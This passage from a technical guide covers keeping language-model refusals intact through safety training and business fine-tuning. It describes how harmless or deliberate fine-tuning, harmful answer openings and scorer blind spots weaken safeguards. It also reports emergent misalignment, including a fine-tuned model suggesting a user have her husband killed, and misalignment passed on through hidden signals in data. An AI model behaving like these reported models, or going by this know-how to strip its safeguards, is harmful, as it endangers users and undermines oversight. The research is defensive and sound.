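|---|---|---|---|
| None (base) | 41.3% | 39.0% | 41.4% |
| Safety examples without reasons | 26.0% | 9.2% | 30.2% |
| Safety examples with reasons | 7.6% | 5.4% | 6.6% |
| Ordinary DPO | 9.1% | 1.0% | 3.8% |
| Alignment-Weighted DPO | 3.4% | 0.8% | 0.9% |

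The averages include encoded requests, which even the base models rarely fulfilled, presumably because they couldn't decode them. This makes every model look somewhat safer than it is. For Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary DPO left little room for the weighted version to improve. The weighting helped most with requests in other languages, where it lowered the rate from 13.4% to 1.7% for Mistral and from 26.4% to 4.1% for Llama-2. That reduction would matter to a bank that takes complaints in several languages.

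Adding reasons to the safety examples reduced general knowledge only slightly. Llama-3.1-8B scored 58.3% on MMLU after training with the full method and 60.5% after training on safety examples without reasons. Hu and colleagues report that ordinary DPO cut Mistral's score to 41.45%, but they give the same figure for Llama-2, so one may be a copying error. MMLU is also a poor measure of over-refusal. Nguyen and colleagues measured over-refusal and found that adding reasons reduced it.

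The method is sensitive to its settings. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, a learning rate five times the best one raised harmful responses from 0.6% to 6.9% and cut MMLU accuracy from 48.5% to 26.1%, which is about what guessing would give. Building the preference pairs takes the most time. A company can reuse pairs made with another model, but the training then works less well. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses 1.7% of the time when trained on pairs from Llama-2, compared with 0.8% when trained on its own.

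Reasoning alone doesn't make a model safe. Hu and colleagues found that two Phi-4 models built for general reasoning did much worse on safety than their own. When Bach and colleagues supplied harmful openings to the original Qwen-3-8B, it discussed safety in 145 of 384 answers, but 136 of those were still harmful. After targeted completion, it discussed safety in 231 answers, of which 35 were harmful.

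### Rewarding safe partial answers

The training described so far teaches a model when to refuse. A developer can instead train the model to give whatever part of an answer is safe. OpenAI did this for GPT-5 with a reward that multiplies helpfulness by safety.

Suppose an employee asks the bank's assistant for a convincing fake invoice to use in staff training. A finished forgery might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, giving a reward of 0. A flat refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, giving a reward of 0.1. An explanation of the signs that give away a fake invoice might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, giving a reward of 0.6. The explanation therefore gets the highest reward, whereas a reward for refusing would favour the flat refusal.

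The developer needs a wide range of requests, including borderline ones, and reliable scorers for both qualities. It doesn't need an example answer for each request at this stage, because the model writes its own. The main expense is generating and scoring many answers.

The scorer is also the weak point. If it misses a danger in a detailed answer and scores the answer 1 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety, the answer gets a reward of 0.7, more than the safe explanation gets. Training will then favour answers with dangers the scorer tends to miss. A binary reward for refusing is less prone to this error because it never rewards detail.

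The reward alone also doesn't teach the model to recover from a harmful opening. A developer could combine the methods by ending some recovery examples with a safe explanation instead of a refusal. This would also help with Young's concern about answers that stop halfway. The judge's instructions would then have to distinguish safe help from partial help with the harmful task.

### What Scale achieved with Nemotron

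The most recent commercial example is Scale AI's work on two NVIDIA models, published on December 1, 2026. Scale aimed to make one of them, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, resist disguised requests for dangerous help. It measured this with its own FORTRESS benchmark, which has 500 dangerous prompts and 500 harmless prompts that resemble them.

Scale began with supervised fine-tuning on dangerous, borderline and harmless prompts written by its red team, the staff who look for ways to make models misbehave. It then generated further tasks and examples of reasoning with open-weight models and applied DPO. With the model's written reasoning, or "thinking", switched on, the results were:

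| Stage | Adversarial risk score | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 25.8 | 8.0% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 20.8 | No increase |
| After all stages | 15.3 | 12.5% |

Supervised fine-tuning produced almost half of the improvement without adding refusals. The later stages produced the rest, but by the end the model declined about 62 of the 500 harmless prompts, up from 40. Accuracy on a graduate-level science test did not drop. Whether the later stages are worthwhile depends on the deployment. A defence agency might accept the extra refusals, but the bank allows the model to refuse only 2% of the bank's own lawful requests, so it would have reason to test the earlier version too.

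Thinking reduced risk more than the training did. With thinking off, training lowered the risk score from 56.4 to 38.1, but the trained model still did worse than the untrained model with thinking on. A company that turns thinking off to save money could lose more safety than this training adds.

Scale trained Nemotron 3.5 Bolt to decline requests to sort or rank people by guessed traits such as religion. It used reinforcement learning in which the model writes a group of answers to each request and learns from how they compare. Training raised the share of profiling requests that Bolt declined from 8% to 59%. In tenant screening and enforcement, which the training data did not cover, Bolt declined 54%, so it had learned more than a list of examples. It completed the lawful versions of the tasks 99.8% of the time both before and after training.

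The training took 27 GPU-hours and cost about $186 in computing, not counting the work of designing the requests and scoring. Scale found slightly more refusals on one over-refusal benchmark. The larger problem is that Bolt still failed to decline 41% of the profiling requests. Although it had improved greatly from a very low start, a company with a limit like the bank's would still have to reject it for this use.

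Similar training taught Bolt to ignore 93% of planted instructions designed to waste tokens, up from 47%. The bank's complaint letters could also contain planted instructions, but the bank would need to test the training against instructions that might leak data or change a decision.

### Why safer models refuse harmless requests

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces over-refusal to the harmless parts of harmful training requests. For example, a request for help making a deceptive video, in which actors pose as genuine customers, also contains the harmless phrases "can you help me" and "create a video". Training pairs the whole request with a refusal, so the model can learn to associate those phrases with refusing too. The team calls these phrases refusal triggers.

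To test this, the team had GPT-4o rewrite the harmful training requests to remove the harmful intent and keep everything else. A Llama 3 model that had lost its safeguards refused 3.6% of the rewritten requests. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them. After training that also included about 22,000 ordinary Alpaca requests with helpful answers, it still refused 71.4%. When the team reworded the requests to be much less like the originals, the refusal rate fell to 45.4%.

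The remedy is to train on helpful answers to the rewritten requests themselves. The team needed only 248 of them in place of the Alpaca data. It also tried this with recovery-style training of Llama-2, in which a short compliant opening comes before each refusal:

| Test | Before training | With about 22,000 general requests | With 248 matched requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses, HEx-PHI with supplied openings | 62.4% | 3.3% | 5.8% |
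| Harmful responses, SORRY-Bench with supplied openings | 47.6% | 18.2% | 25.1% |
| Refusals of everyday requests | 7.8% | 33.3% | 12.2% |
| Refusals of mathematics problems | 0.2% | 51.2% | 1.0% |
| Refusals of hard borderline requests | 4.9% | 99.9% | 55.3% |

Matched data greatly reduced over-refusal but somewhat increased harmful responses. The team writes that its method brings refusals below their original level, but in most of its results refusals are above that level.

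The comparison may also overstate how badly general data works. When Qi and colleagues used Alpaca requests in recovery training for the same Llama-2 model, its accuracy on the same set of mathematics problems barely changed, from 25.5% to 25.2%, which is hard to reconcile with a model that refuses half of the problems. Unlike Xue and colleagues, Qi and colleagues trained on the model's own earlier answers to the Alpaca requests, which may have kept its behaviour more stable. Xue and colleagues also counted refusals by searching for set phrases, which can misclassify answers.

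Even so, the remedy takes little extra work and fits the bank's requirements well. The bank already pairs harmful requests with lawful twins for testing, and it or its vendor can write a separate set for training. Fraud victims' letters deserve the most attention because they share so much vocabulary with requests to commit fraud. The bank must keep the training twins out of the release test, or it will learn only that the model has memorized them.

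## Adapting a model without losing its refusals

Once the bank has chosen and strengthened a model, it fine-tunes the model on 20,000 complaint letters and the staff's replies. This is the step most companies control. They choose the examples and how long to train, and if they hold the weights, they can also limit how much the weights change. Training on the bank's letters can weaken the model's refusals, even though nothing in them teaches it to help with fraud.

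### Why harmless data can weaken refusals

In experiments by Qi and colleagues, fine-tuning on dialogue summaries raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's harmful-response rate from 1.5% to 23.4%. Fine-tuning on the same data raised Gemma-1.1-7B-IT's rate only from 1.8% to 2.0%. Both models are old now, but the contrast shows that the training data alone doesn't determine how much a model's refusals weaken.

Safety training has most of its effect on the first few tokens of an answer. When a model is fine-tuned on a set of summaries, every example begins with the summary itself, so training makes a direct answer a more likely opening, and no example shows a case where refusing is right. Qi and colleagues suggest that the strong training signal at these first tokens helps explain why even benign fine-tuning damages refusals.

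Training examples that the model would have refused by mistake carry a particular risk. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) takes harmless requests that an aligned model refuses, pairs them with harmless answers, and examines when learning to answer them carries over to harmful requests. The bank has many such examples. If its model tends to refuse letters from fraud victims, training on those letters corrects a real fault, but it may also teach the model to answer people who want to commit fraud.

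The damage also shows inside the model. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama-2-7B-Chat with a version that other researchers had fine-tuned on medical text. At the layer studied, harmful requests produced a signal along the refusal direction that was about a quarter weaker in the medical model. Almost all of the drop came from changes in the inputs the layer received from earlier layers, rather than changes to its own weights. Freezing only the layer where refusal is easiest to see would therefore probably not protect the model's refusals.

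### How much business training has cost

The most systematic measurements in business domains come from Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, who trained adapters on 9,502 healthcare examples, 15,000 legal ones and 15,000 financial ones. Two of the models had safety training to lose. Their harmful-response rates on 200 plainly worded requests, averaged over three runs, were:

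| Model | Before | After healthcare | After legal | After finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 1.5% | 11.8% | 2.2% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.5% | 13.3% | 10.2% | 11.2% |

Most of these losses are modest, but only the legal version of Gemma stayed within the one-point rise the bank allows. A third model, TinyLlama, refused none of the 200 requests before training, so training could not lower its refusal rate.

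These rates count every answer without a refusal phrase as harmful, so even punctuation can affect them. An earlier version of the paper reported that legal training had raised Llama's rate to 70.2%, but the scoring program was looking for straight apostrophes, and the model had written many of its refusals with curly ones. Correcting this lowered the rate to 10.2%. A company that sees refusals drop sharply after fine-tuning should read a few dozen answers before discarding the model.

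Other teams have measured much larger losses. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) trained an adapter for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on medical exam questions, and the model then fulfilled 33–38% of harmful requests, depending on the test set. One of the three sets contains requests phrased to get round refusals, but the rate was still 35% on a set of ordinary harmful instructions. Bigger models aren't necessarily safer. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports average harmfulness scores, from 0 to 1, after fine-tuning on Dolly, a public set of general instructions. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.30, Qwen2.5-14B 0.20 and Qwen2.5-32B 0.22, all well above their scores before training. That training used a learning rate two and a half times Paramkusham's, which may explain some of the difference.

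A general test can also miss failures in the company's own field. The medical version of Llama-2 that Chhabra and colleagues tested fulfilled none of 100 general harmful requests, but 28.8% of harmful medical ones. A finance version of Gemma-2-9B fulfilled 21% of the general requests and 71.8% of harmful financial ones. The team gives no figures for the official models on the same requests, so fine-tuning may not have caused all of these failures. The gap matters more to the bank than its cause, because fraud requests are the kind its staff might type.

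Adaptation can also do damage that refusals don't measure. Healthcare training cut Gemma-2 2B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, from 0.531 to 0.462. Paramkusham considers this kind of loss the main downside of adaptation. However, Llama 3.2 1B improved slightly on the same test after legal and financial training.

These measurements are from 2026, but most of the models came out in 2024, and all have between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Harmful-response rates after fine-tuning range from 0% to 72%, depending on the model, the training and the test. The bank can't assume that any of these rates applies to its own model, so it has to measure that model's rate.

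### Selecting and screening the data

The bank first has to decide which letters and replies to use. It should start with the replies, since the model learns to write those. If a former employee routinely told customers they had no right to appeal, the model will learn to say so too, and training on bad advice can affect much more than the advice the model gives.

The choice of harmless examples also matters. *Safety Offset Learning* describes 2024 work by He and colleagues, who found that safety degraded when they trained on harmless examples that resembled harmful data in the model's internal states or in their effect on its weights. At the bank, such examples would probably include the letters about fraud and threats. The bank can't drop these letters, because the assistant has to handle them well. It can train one trial adapter with them and another without, then compare the harmful-response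 rates. If the letters raise the rate, the bank will need to balance them with examples of refusal.

Untidy data seems to matter less. Paramkusham added misleading sentences to about 60% of the training examples, and in some cases wrong labels, and found no consistent effect on refusals or truthfulness. The bank's reviewers should therefore spend more time on what the replies advise than on stray text in the letters.

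Screening is not sufficient, however, because training data can look harmless to any reviewer or filter and still make a model harmful.

### Mixing in safety examples

A company can include refusals in its own training data so that training keeps reinforcing them. The usual starting point is to make safety examples about 3% of the data, a figure from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023). The team added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general instructions and trained three models on each mixture. Most of the safety examples paired a malicious instruction with a refusal that GPT-3.5 had written and the team had checked. A few hundred made the models substantially safer without a significant loss on standard tests. With too many, the models began refusing harmless questions, such as how to kill weeds, that resembled dangerous ones.

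The original LLaMA and Falcon models in this study had no safety training to preserve. The study shows that a few hundred refusals among thousands of ordinary examples can have an effect, but it doesn't show that 3% will preserve an aligned model's refusals. The length of training also matters. *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses* (2024) found little over-refusal early in training and more as the models became safer, with both its own method and that of Bianchi and colleagues.

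The content of the safety examples can matter more than their number. Paramkusham mixed the preferred answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset into the business data to try to preserve refusals. The harmful-response rate of the two safety-trained models rose by a further 9.6 points on average, and by 44.7 points for Gemma-2 2B on healthcare. The legal and financial mixtures also contained over four times as much business data, which could explain the increase in those runs, but the amount in the healthcare runs was unchanged. The likelier cause is that most of the preferred answers in HH-RLHF are helpful replies, not refusals. Training an adapter on these answers alone raised Gemma's harmful-response rate from 1.5% to 24.5%. It is therefore worth reading a sample of a safety dataset before training on it, even if the dataset has a good reputation.

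The results also varied greatly with the random seed. Three otherwise identical runs on the financial data gave Gemma harmful-response rates of 2.0%, 15.0% and 69.5%. A company that trained once and got 2.0% would have thought the method worked.

For the bank, 3% is about 600 refusals of fraud, privacy and profiling requests. It should add a similar number of closely matched lawful requests with helpful answers, since such matching greatly reduced over-refusal in the work of Xue and colleagues. Some of the refusals should come after the start of a harmful answer, or fine-tuning may erase the model's training to stop partway through one and refuse.

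If the bank has written policies but few examples, it could consider training the model from the policies. *PolicyAlign* (2026) tested such a method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in medicine, law and finance. On two tests of legal safety, the method produced less harmful answers than the other methods compared. Unlike supervised fine-tuning, it did not reduce the model's legal ability.

### Constraining the first tokens

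Safety examples influence the weights indirectly. A company that controls the training software can also restrain the changes themselves. Since fine-tuning does much of its damage at the start of an answer, Qi and colleagues designed a training objective that resists change there and leaves later tokens almost free. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises the sum of −log *P*(*y*ₜ) over the tokens of each example answer. The constrained version minimises

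−Σ (2/*β*ₜ) × log *σ*(*β*ₜ × log(*P*(*y*ₜ) / *P*₀(*y*ₜ)))

Here *y*ₜ is the token at position *t* of the example answer. Given the request and the earlier tokens, *P* is the probability that the model in training assigns to *y*ₜ, and *P*₀ is the probability that the original aligned model assigned to it. The function *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The parameter *β*ₜ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the original at position *t*, and dividing by *β*ₜ gives every position the same training signal at the start.

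The effect is easier to see in the gradient, which is the ordinary gradient for that token multiplied by

2 / (1 + (*P*/*P*₀)^*β*ₜ)

At the start of training, *P* equals *P*₀, so the multiplier is 1. If training has tripled a token's probability and *β*ₜ is 2, the multiplier has fallen to 2/(1 + 9), or 0.2, and training has nearly stopped raising that probability. If *β*ₜ is 0.1, the multiplier is still 0.95. Qi and colleagues set *β*ₜ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for all later ones.

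They then fine-tuned both models on three harmless tasks, with and without the constraint. The task scores measure word overlap with a reference answer for summaries and database queries, and correct answers for mathematics (the GSM8K problems):

| Model and task | Harmful responses, ordinary | Harmful responses, constrained | Task score, ordinary | Task score, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
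| Llama-2, summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Llama-2, database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| Llama-2, mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |
| Gemma, summaries | 2.0% | 2.4% | 51.5 | 51.9 |
| Gemma, database queries | 2.8% | 2.4% | 99.2 | 98.6 |
| Gemma, mathematics | 2.9% | 1.7% | 63.3 | 63.6 |

With the constraint, Llama kept nearly all its gains on summaries and queries and lost few of its refusals. The tradeoff was worse in mathematics, where the constraint gave up about a quarter of Llama's improvement over its score of 25.5 before training, and the model fulfilled about four fewer of the 330 harmful requests. Gemma had little for the constraint to protect. A company should therefore fine-tune normally first and add the constraint only if refusals fall. It should also try raising the learning rate gradually over the first steps, which worked almost as well as the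 constraint for Llama on the summaries.

The extra computation is small. The example answers don't change during training, so the company can run the original model over them once and store the probabilities. A company that uses a hosted fine-tuning service could train with this objective only if the service offered it.

Another problem is that the bank's drafting tool writes the opening of each reply, so the model may never choose the five tokens that the constraint protects. The bank then relies on the model's training to recover and refuse later in the answer, and a *β*ₜ of 0.1 does little to preserve that training. The bank could extend the stronger setting over more tokens, but the model would probably learn less from the bank's letters. Qi and colleagues tested the constraint on the standard chat models, not on one that already had recovery training.

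### Protecting the refusal directions

RefusalGuard, which Asif and Amiri published in May 2026, protects the model's internal states instead of its first words. It works in four steps:

1. The researcher runs the aligned model before fine-tuning and finds a small set of directions linked to refusal at each of several layers. This extends the single refusal direction to a group.
2. All the model's weights stay frozen. At the chosen layers, small trainable modules adjust the internal states of selected tokens as the model runs.
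3. For each adjustment, the software works out how much of it lies along the refusal directions, squares the length of that part and averages the results.
4. Training minimises the ordinary task loss plus *λ* times this penalty, and changes only the small modules.

Suppose the internal state has two numbers and the only refusal direction is (0.6, 0.8). An adjustment of (1, 2) has a component of 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2 along that direction, so its penalty is 2.2², or 4.84. An adjustment of (4, −3) is more than twice as long, but its component is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, so its penalty is 0. The model can therefore still learn in directions that have little to do with refusal.

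The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after training on harmless data, over three sets of harmful requests, were:

| Training data | Harmful responses, ordinary adapter | Harmful responses, RefusalGuard | Task accuracy, ordinary adapter | Task accuracy, RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 34–39% | 3.5–5.0% | 81.0% | 79.3% |
| Medical questions | 33–38% | 4.0–5.2% | 79.2% | 77.5% |
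| General instructions | 34.5–39.5% | 4.8–5.5% | 82.7% | 80.4% |

Unlike an ordinary adapter, RefusalGuard leaves the weights unchanged and applies the penalty. A separate experiment suggests that the penalty is mostly what preserves the model's refusals. With no penalty (*λ* = 0), the harmful-response rate rose from 7% to 41%. With *λ* = 0.1, it rose to 12%, and task performance fell only from 78.1% to 77.2%. With *λ* = 0.5, the rate stayed at 7%, but task performance fell to 74.9%.

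Some of the paper's figures are hard to reconcile. After the medical training, RefusalGuard refused 96% of one set of harmful requests, yet 24% of its answers to that set were rated at or near the highest level of harmfulness. A refusal shouldn't receive such a rating, so at least one of the two scores must be measuring something else. The ordinary adapter's figures have the same problem, since it refused 65% of the requests but 42% of its answers were rated that harmful. The improvement is probably real, because every measure moved in the same direction, but a company shouldn't rely on the model failing to refuse only 4% of harmful requests.

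The adjustments also have a practical drawback, because the serving software has to apply them every time the model runs. If somebody loads the model without them, it loses the business training but keeps its original refusals, which is better than losing the refusals and keeping the training.

### Repairing the model afterwards

A company may discover the damage only after training, or may download a fine-tuned model whose training data it has never seen. Chhabra and colleagues propose SPECTRA, a repair that needs no further training. It has three steps:

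1. The company computes the refusal direction *r* from the official model, before anybody fine-tuned it.
2. It runs harmful requests through the fine-tuned model and records what a chosen weight matrix *W* produces. A standard decomposition finds the main directions in those outputs, and a matrix *Π* keeps only the part of any output that lies along them.
3. It replaces *W* with *W* + *α* *r* *r*ᵀ *Π* *W*, where *α* sets the strength of the repair.

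Where the matrix previously produced the output *h*, it now produces *h* + *α*(*r*ᵀ*Πh*)*r*. Suppose *r* is (0.6, 0.8), *α* is 0.1, and a harmful request gives an output of (4, 3) that *Π* leaves unchanged. Then *r*ᵀ*Πh* is 4.8, and the repair adds 0.1 × 4.8 = 0.48 along the refusal direction. For a harmless request, *Π* should remove most of the output, so the repair should add almost nothing.

The team applied the repair to five models that others had fine-tuned, and measured harmful responses on requests from each model's own field. To check for over-refusal, they used 1,000 ordinary instructions:

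| Fine-tuned model | Harmful responses before repair | After repair | Change in over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, medical | 28.8% | 11.6% | +0.2 points |
| Llama-2, law | 17.0% | 6.5% | −0.8 points |
| Llama-2, finance | 8.5% | 7.1% | +0.1 points |
| Gemma-2, medical | 20.0% | 5.4% | +0.3 points |
| Gemma-2, finance | 71.8% | 7.0% | +1.3 points |

The repair used no requests from these fields, so its success with four of the models is impressive. For the fifth, the finance version of Llama-2, the change was two answers out of 142. Scores on the business tasks rose or fell by at most about three points, although the finance version of Gemma also lost five points on a general reading test. None of the five repaired models would meet the bank's 2% limit.

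SPECTRA's small changes in over-refusal were measured on ordinary instructions, which rarely resemble harmful requests, so they are weak evidence of how a model would handle letters from fraud victims. The test does show that SPECTRA causes less over-refusal than cruder repairs. On the same 1,000 instructions, SafeMERGE, which merges selected layers with those of a safer model, raised over-refusal by 15 points on average, and adding the refusal direction while the model runs raised it by 94. Chhabra and colleagues also adjusted the strength of the repair for each model, and any company using it would have to do the same.

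More training, the obvious alternative, can fail without any visible error. Paramkusham applied preference optimisation to the fine-tuned models with 5,000 pairs of answers, but their harmful-response rates barely changed because the models didn't learn to tell the preferred answers from the rejected ones. The loss stayed at about 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2), which is the value for a model that can't distinguish the two. Further training on harmless data may also repair only part of the damage. In an example from *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), it lowered a judge's misalignment score for one image description from 95 to 55 out of 100, but the new description was still judgmental and stereotyped.

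### Merging and compression

Merging offers a cheap way to add safety after fine-tuning. The company trains one adapter on its business data and another on refusals, then adds both to the model. If the business adapter's change to a weight matrix is *B*₁*A*₁ and the safety adapter's is *B*₂*A*₂, the merged model should use

*W* + *B*₁*A*₁ + *λ**B*₂*A*₂

where *λ* sets the share of the safety adapter. It is tempting to average or add the small matrices directly, which gives (*B*₁ + *λ**B*₂)(*A*₁ + *λ**A*₂). Multiplied out, this contains *λ*² instead of *λ* in front of the safety change, as well as two cross terms, *λ**B*₁*A*₂ and *λ**B*₂*A*₁, that correspond to nothing either adapter learned.

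Paramkusham made this mistake in an earlier version of the study, with *λ* = 0.5, and also left out part of the safety adapter. The faulty merge raised harmful responses by 9.1 points on average and the correct one by 1.3, so the error accounted for most of the apparent harm. The correct merge still didn't make the models safer on average, presumably because the safety adapter came from the same HH-RLHF answers that had weakened Gemma on their own. It also lowered Gemma's TruthfulQA score by another 0.04. Zong and colleagues found, when they copied weights between models, that adding more from a safer model can reduce refusals, so a company should test several values of *λ*.

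Compression rounds a model's weights, which can erase a small repair even though it adds no new behaviour. Suppose the compressed format allows values 0.02 apart near a certain weight. If a repair moves that weight from 0.061 to 0.066, both values round to 0.06 and the repair is lost. If it moves another weight from 0.069 to 0.071, rounding turns a change of 0.002 into one of 0.02. Over billions of weights, many such errors cancel out. But the repair methods that do least harm to a model's usefulness make small changes to its weights, and rounding is most likely to distort small changes.

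Results for an uncompressed model therefore don't show whether the compressed model will still refuse. Paramkusham trained the business adapters on top of 4-bit weights but tested the models at 16 bits, so even that study doesn't show how a 4-bit assistant would behave. The bank can check whether compression has weakened its model's refusals by running the same requests through the model before and after. It should finish all training, merging and repair first, compress once, and then test the compressed file against the bank's limits. If that file fails and the uncompressed one passes, the simplest remedy is to use more bits, which takes more memory.

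### When narrow training changes conduct broadly

Besides causing a model to stop refusing, fine-tuning on a narrow task can make it behave badly in situations unrelated to that task. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave malicious answers to ordinary questions. For example, it told a user who was tired of her husband to consider having him killed. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's.

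The team trained other models for comparison. Secure code didn't have this effect, and the same insecure code didn't either when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. This suggests that the model learns from the apparent intent to deceive. Models trained to accept harmful requests did so without turning malicious in general, while the insecure-code models typically still refused such requests. A company that tests only refusals could therefore pass a model that gives its customers dangerous advice.

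Training on bad advice can also cause misalignment. Betley and colleagues describe other teams' experiments in which bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports produced misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) finds that the kind of misaligned behavior depends on the data. Insecure code tends to produce models that seek control and violate privacy, while incorrect advice produces directly harmful recommendations. The bank should therefore check its archive for misleading replies before training.

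Later work suggests the effect is less common than the first results implied. The 20% came from eight questions the researchers had picked for their interesting answers, and on a larger set they had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models. Each model was trained on secure code and on insecure code in two separate runs, and the resulting versions were compared on how they completed 240 sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which are among the largest, became significantly more misaligned in both runs. Three others did so in one run. On this evidence, the bank's 8-billion-parameter model is at low risk from flawed code, though medical training has affected some smaller models.

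Schreiber and Goldstein also found that the misalignment usually appeared late, after the model had learned most of its task. Stopping at the last checkpoint without significant misalignment kept 93% of the task skill on average, with at least 90% in five of the seven affected runs and 75% in the worst. They had no access to GPT-4o's checkpoints, but training it at 3% of the usual learning rate removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly all the skill.

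Betley and colleagues doubt that stopping early is enough. In their runs with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, misalignment was already growing after about 40 steps, while the model was still getting better at its task. Their findings differ from Schreiber and Goldstein's partly because the two groups use different standards. Schreiber and Goldstein call a checkpoint safe if 720 answers show no statistically significant difference from the model trained on secure code, so a small difference could remain. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule on one narrow task and found no run that learned the task equally well and was better aligned overall. Some of the benefit of stopping early may come from learning less.

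A remedy may also hide misalignment without removing it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reviews several remedies. Three mitigations that developers use in practice reduced misaligned answers, but particular cues, some of them harmless, still triggered them. Early stopping removed the misalignment in one model and only suppressed it in another. Betley and colleagues found that questions formatted like the training data brought out more misaligned answers, so the bank should format some of its test questions as complaint letters.

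Distillation, in which a company trains a smaller or cheaper model on a larger model's answers, can pass on the larger model's misalignment. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a version of GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code generated only sequences of numbers. The researchers removed every sequence containing a number with sinister associations, such as 666, but training a second model on the rest could still make it misaligned. A company should therefore test the larger model's behaviour before using its answers, even if those answers look harmless.

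Distillation can also lose refusals if the bank trains a small model only on its assistant's summaries, because that data contains no examples of the assistant refusing. The training data should include the assistant's refusals and its answers to similar but lawful requests, and the bank should test the small model as it would any new model.

### Choosing a method

Most companies should start with the cheapest measures before they try anything that needs special software. They can read their training data, add example refusals that are each paired with an answer to a similar but lawful request, raise the learning rate gradually and save several checkpoints.

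| Situation | Method | Cost | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A provider fine-tunes a hosted model for the company | Screen the replies; mix in about 3% refusals, plus lawful twins; use a lower learning rate if the provider allows it | Staff time to write and check several hundred examples | Harmful responses rise, the model declines the twins, or results differ widely between runs |
| The company trains an open-weight model on ordinary business data | The same, with a gradual start and several saved checkpoints | Extra storage and testing | Every checkpoint that does the job well also refuses less than the original model |
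| Refusals still fall, mainly in the first words of an answer | Token-wise constraint | One pass of the original model over the data; up to a quarter of the task gain in the published tests | Task scores stall, or the model fails when software supplies the opening |
| Refusals still fall and the company can change its serving software | RefusalGuard | Custom training and serving; about two points of task accuracy | Refusal counts look good but a judge still finds harmful answers |
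| The model is already fine-tuned and retraining is impractical | SPECTRA | Access to the original weights; adjusting the strength for each model | Requests from the company's own field still succeed |
| The company combines a business adapter with a safety adapter | Add the full weight changes and test several proportions | Seconds of computing for each merge, plus a full test | The safety adapter weakens refusals when used alone |
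| The company compresses the model | Compress last and test the compressed file | A second round of testing; more memory if it needs more bits | The compressed file fulfils requests that the uncompressed one refused |
| The data may contain bad advice or flawed code | Remove it; otherwise stop early | Review time; up to a quarter of the task skill in the published tests | Malicious answers to ordinary questions, even though refusals look normal |
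| The company distils a larger model into a smaller one | Test the larger model first; include its refusals in the data | Generating and checking the extra answers | The small model does its task well but rarely refuses |

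## Making refusals resist deliberate removal

The methods for preserving refusals during adaptation work only if the person adapting the model uses them, and someone who wants the refusals gone won't. Tamper resistance is meant to preserve refusals even when someone tries to remove them by changing the model's weights or internal states. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to do this, but none has yet made refusals hold up in thorough outside tests without badly damaging the model.

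### When a company needs it

A bank that keeps its model on its own servers can rely mostly on access controls and file checks, but these stop working once others have copies of the weights. If the bank gives its complaint assistant to 40 small lenders to run on their own machines, the bank can't see how they use the model, stop them from switching off its filters, or recall the copies if it finds a fault. The bank may also be liable. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that tort law expects developers to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, which might include harm from a model that others can easily alter.

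An insider poses a similar threat on a smaller scale. The file check at loading catches altered weights, but it misses a copy that an employee takes home and software that changes the model's internal states at runtime without altering the file.

Customers who fine-tune a model through a hosted service are easier to handle, because the provider keeps the weights and can refuse to serve a model that fails safety tests. These customers can disguise harmful training data as harmless, so screening the data isn't enough alone.

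Someone may already have tampered with a model of unknown origin. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Open-weight models also tend to pass through many people, any of whom can introduce harmful behaviour. Making the original model resistant to tampering might make copies without safeguards rarer, but a company still has to test the copy it has.

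Developers publish little that would help a company judge any of this. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no sign in public disclosures that developers of leading open-weight models thoroughly test what those models can do once their safeguards are removed. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported the results of deliberately harmful fine-tuning before release.

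### Rehearsing the attack during training

The best-known defence, TAR (tampering attack resistance), comes from Tamirisa and colleagues. The developer first gives the model an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training, and then repeats two nested steps:

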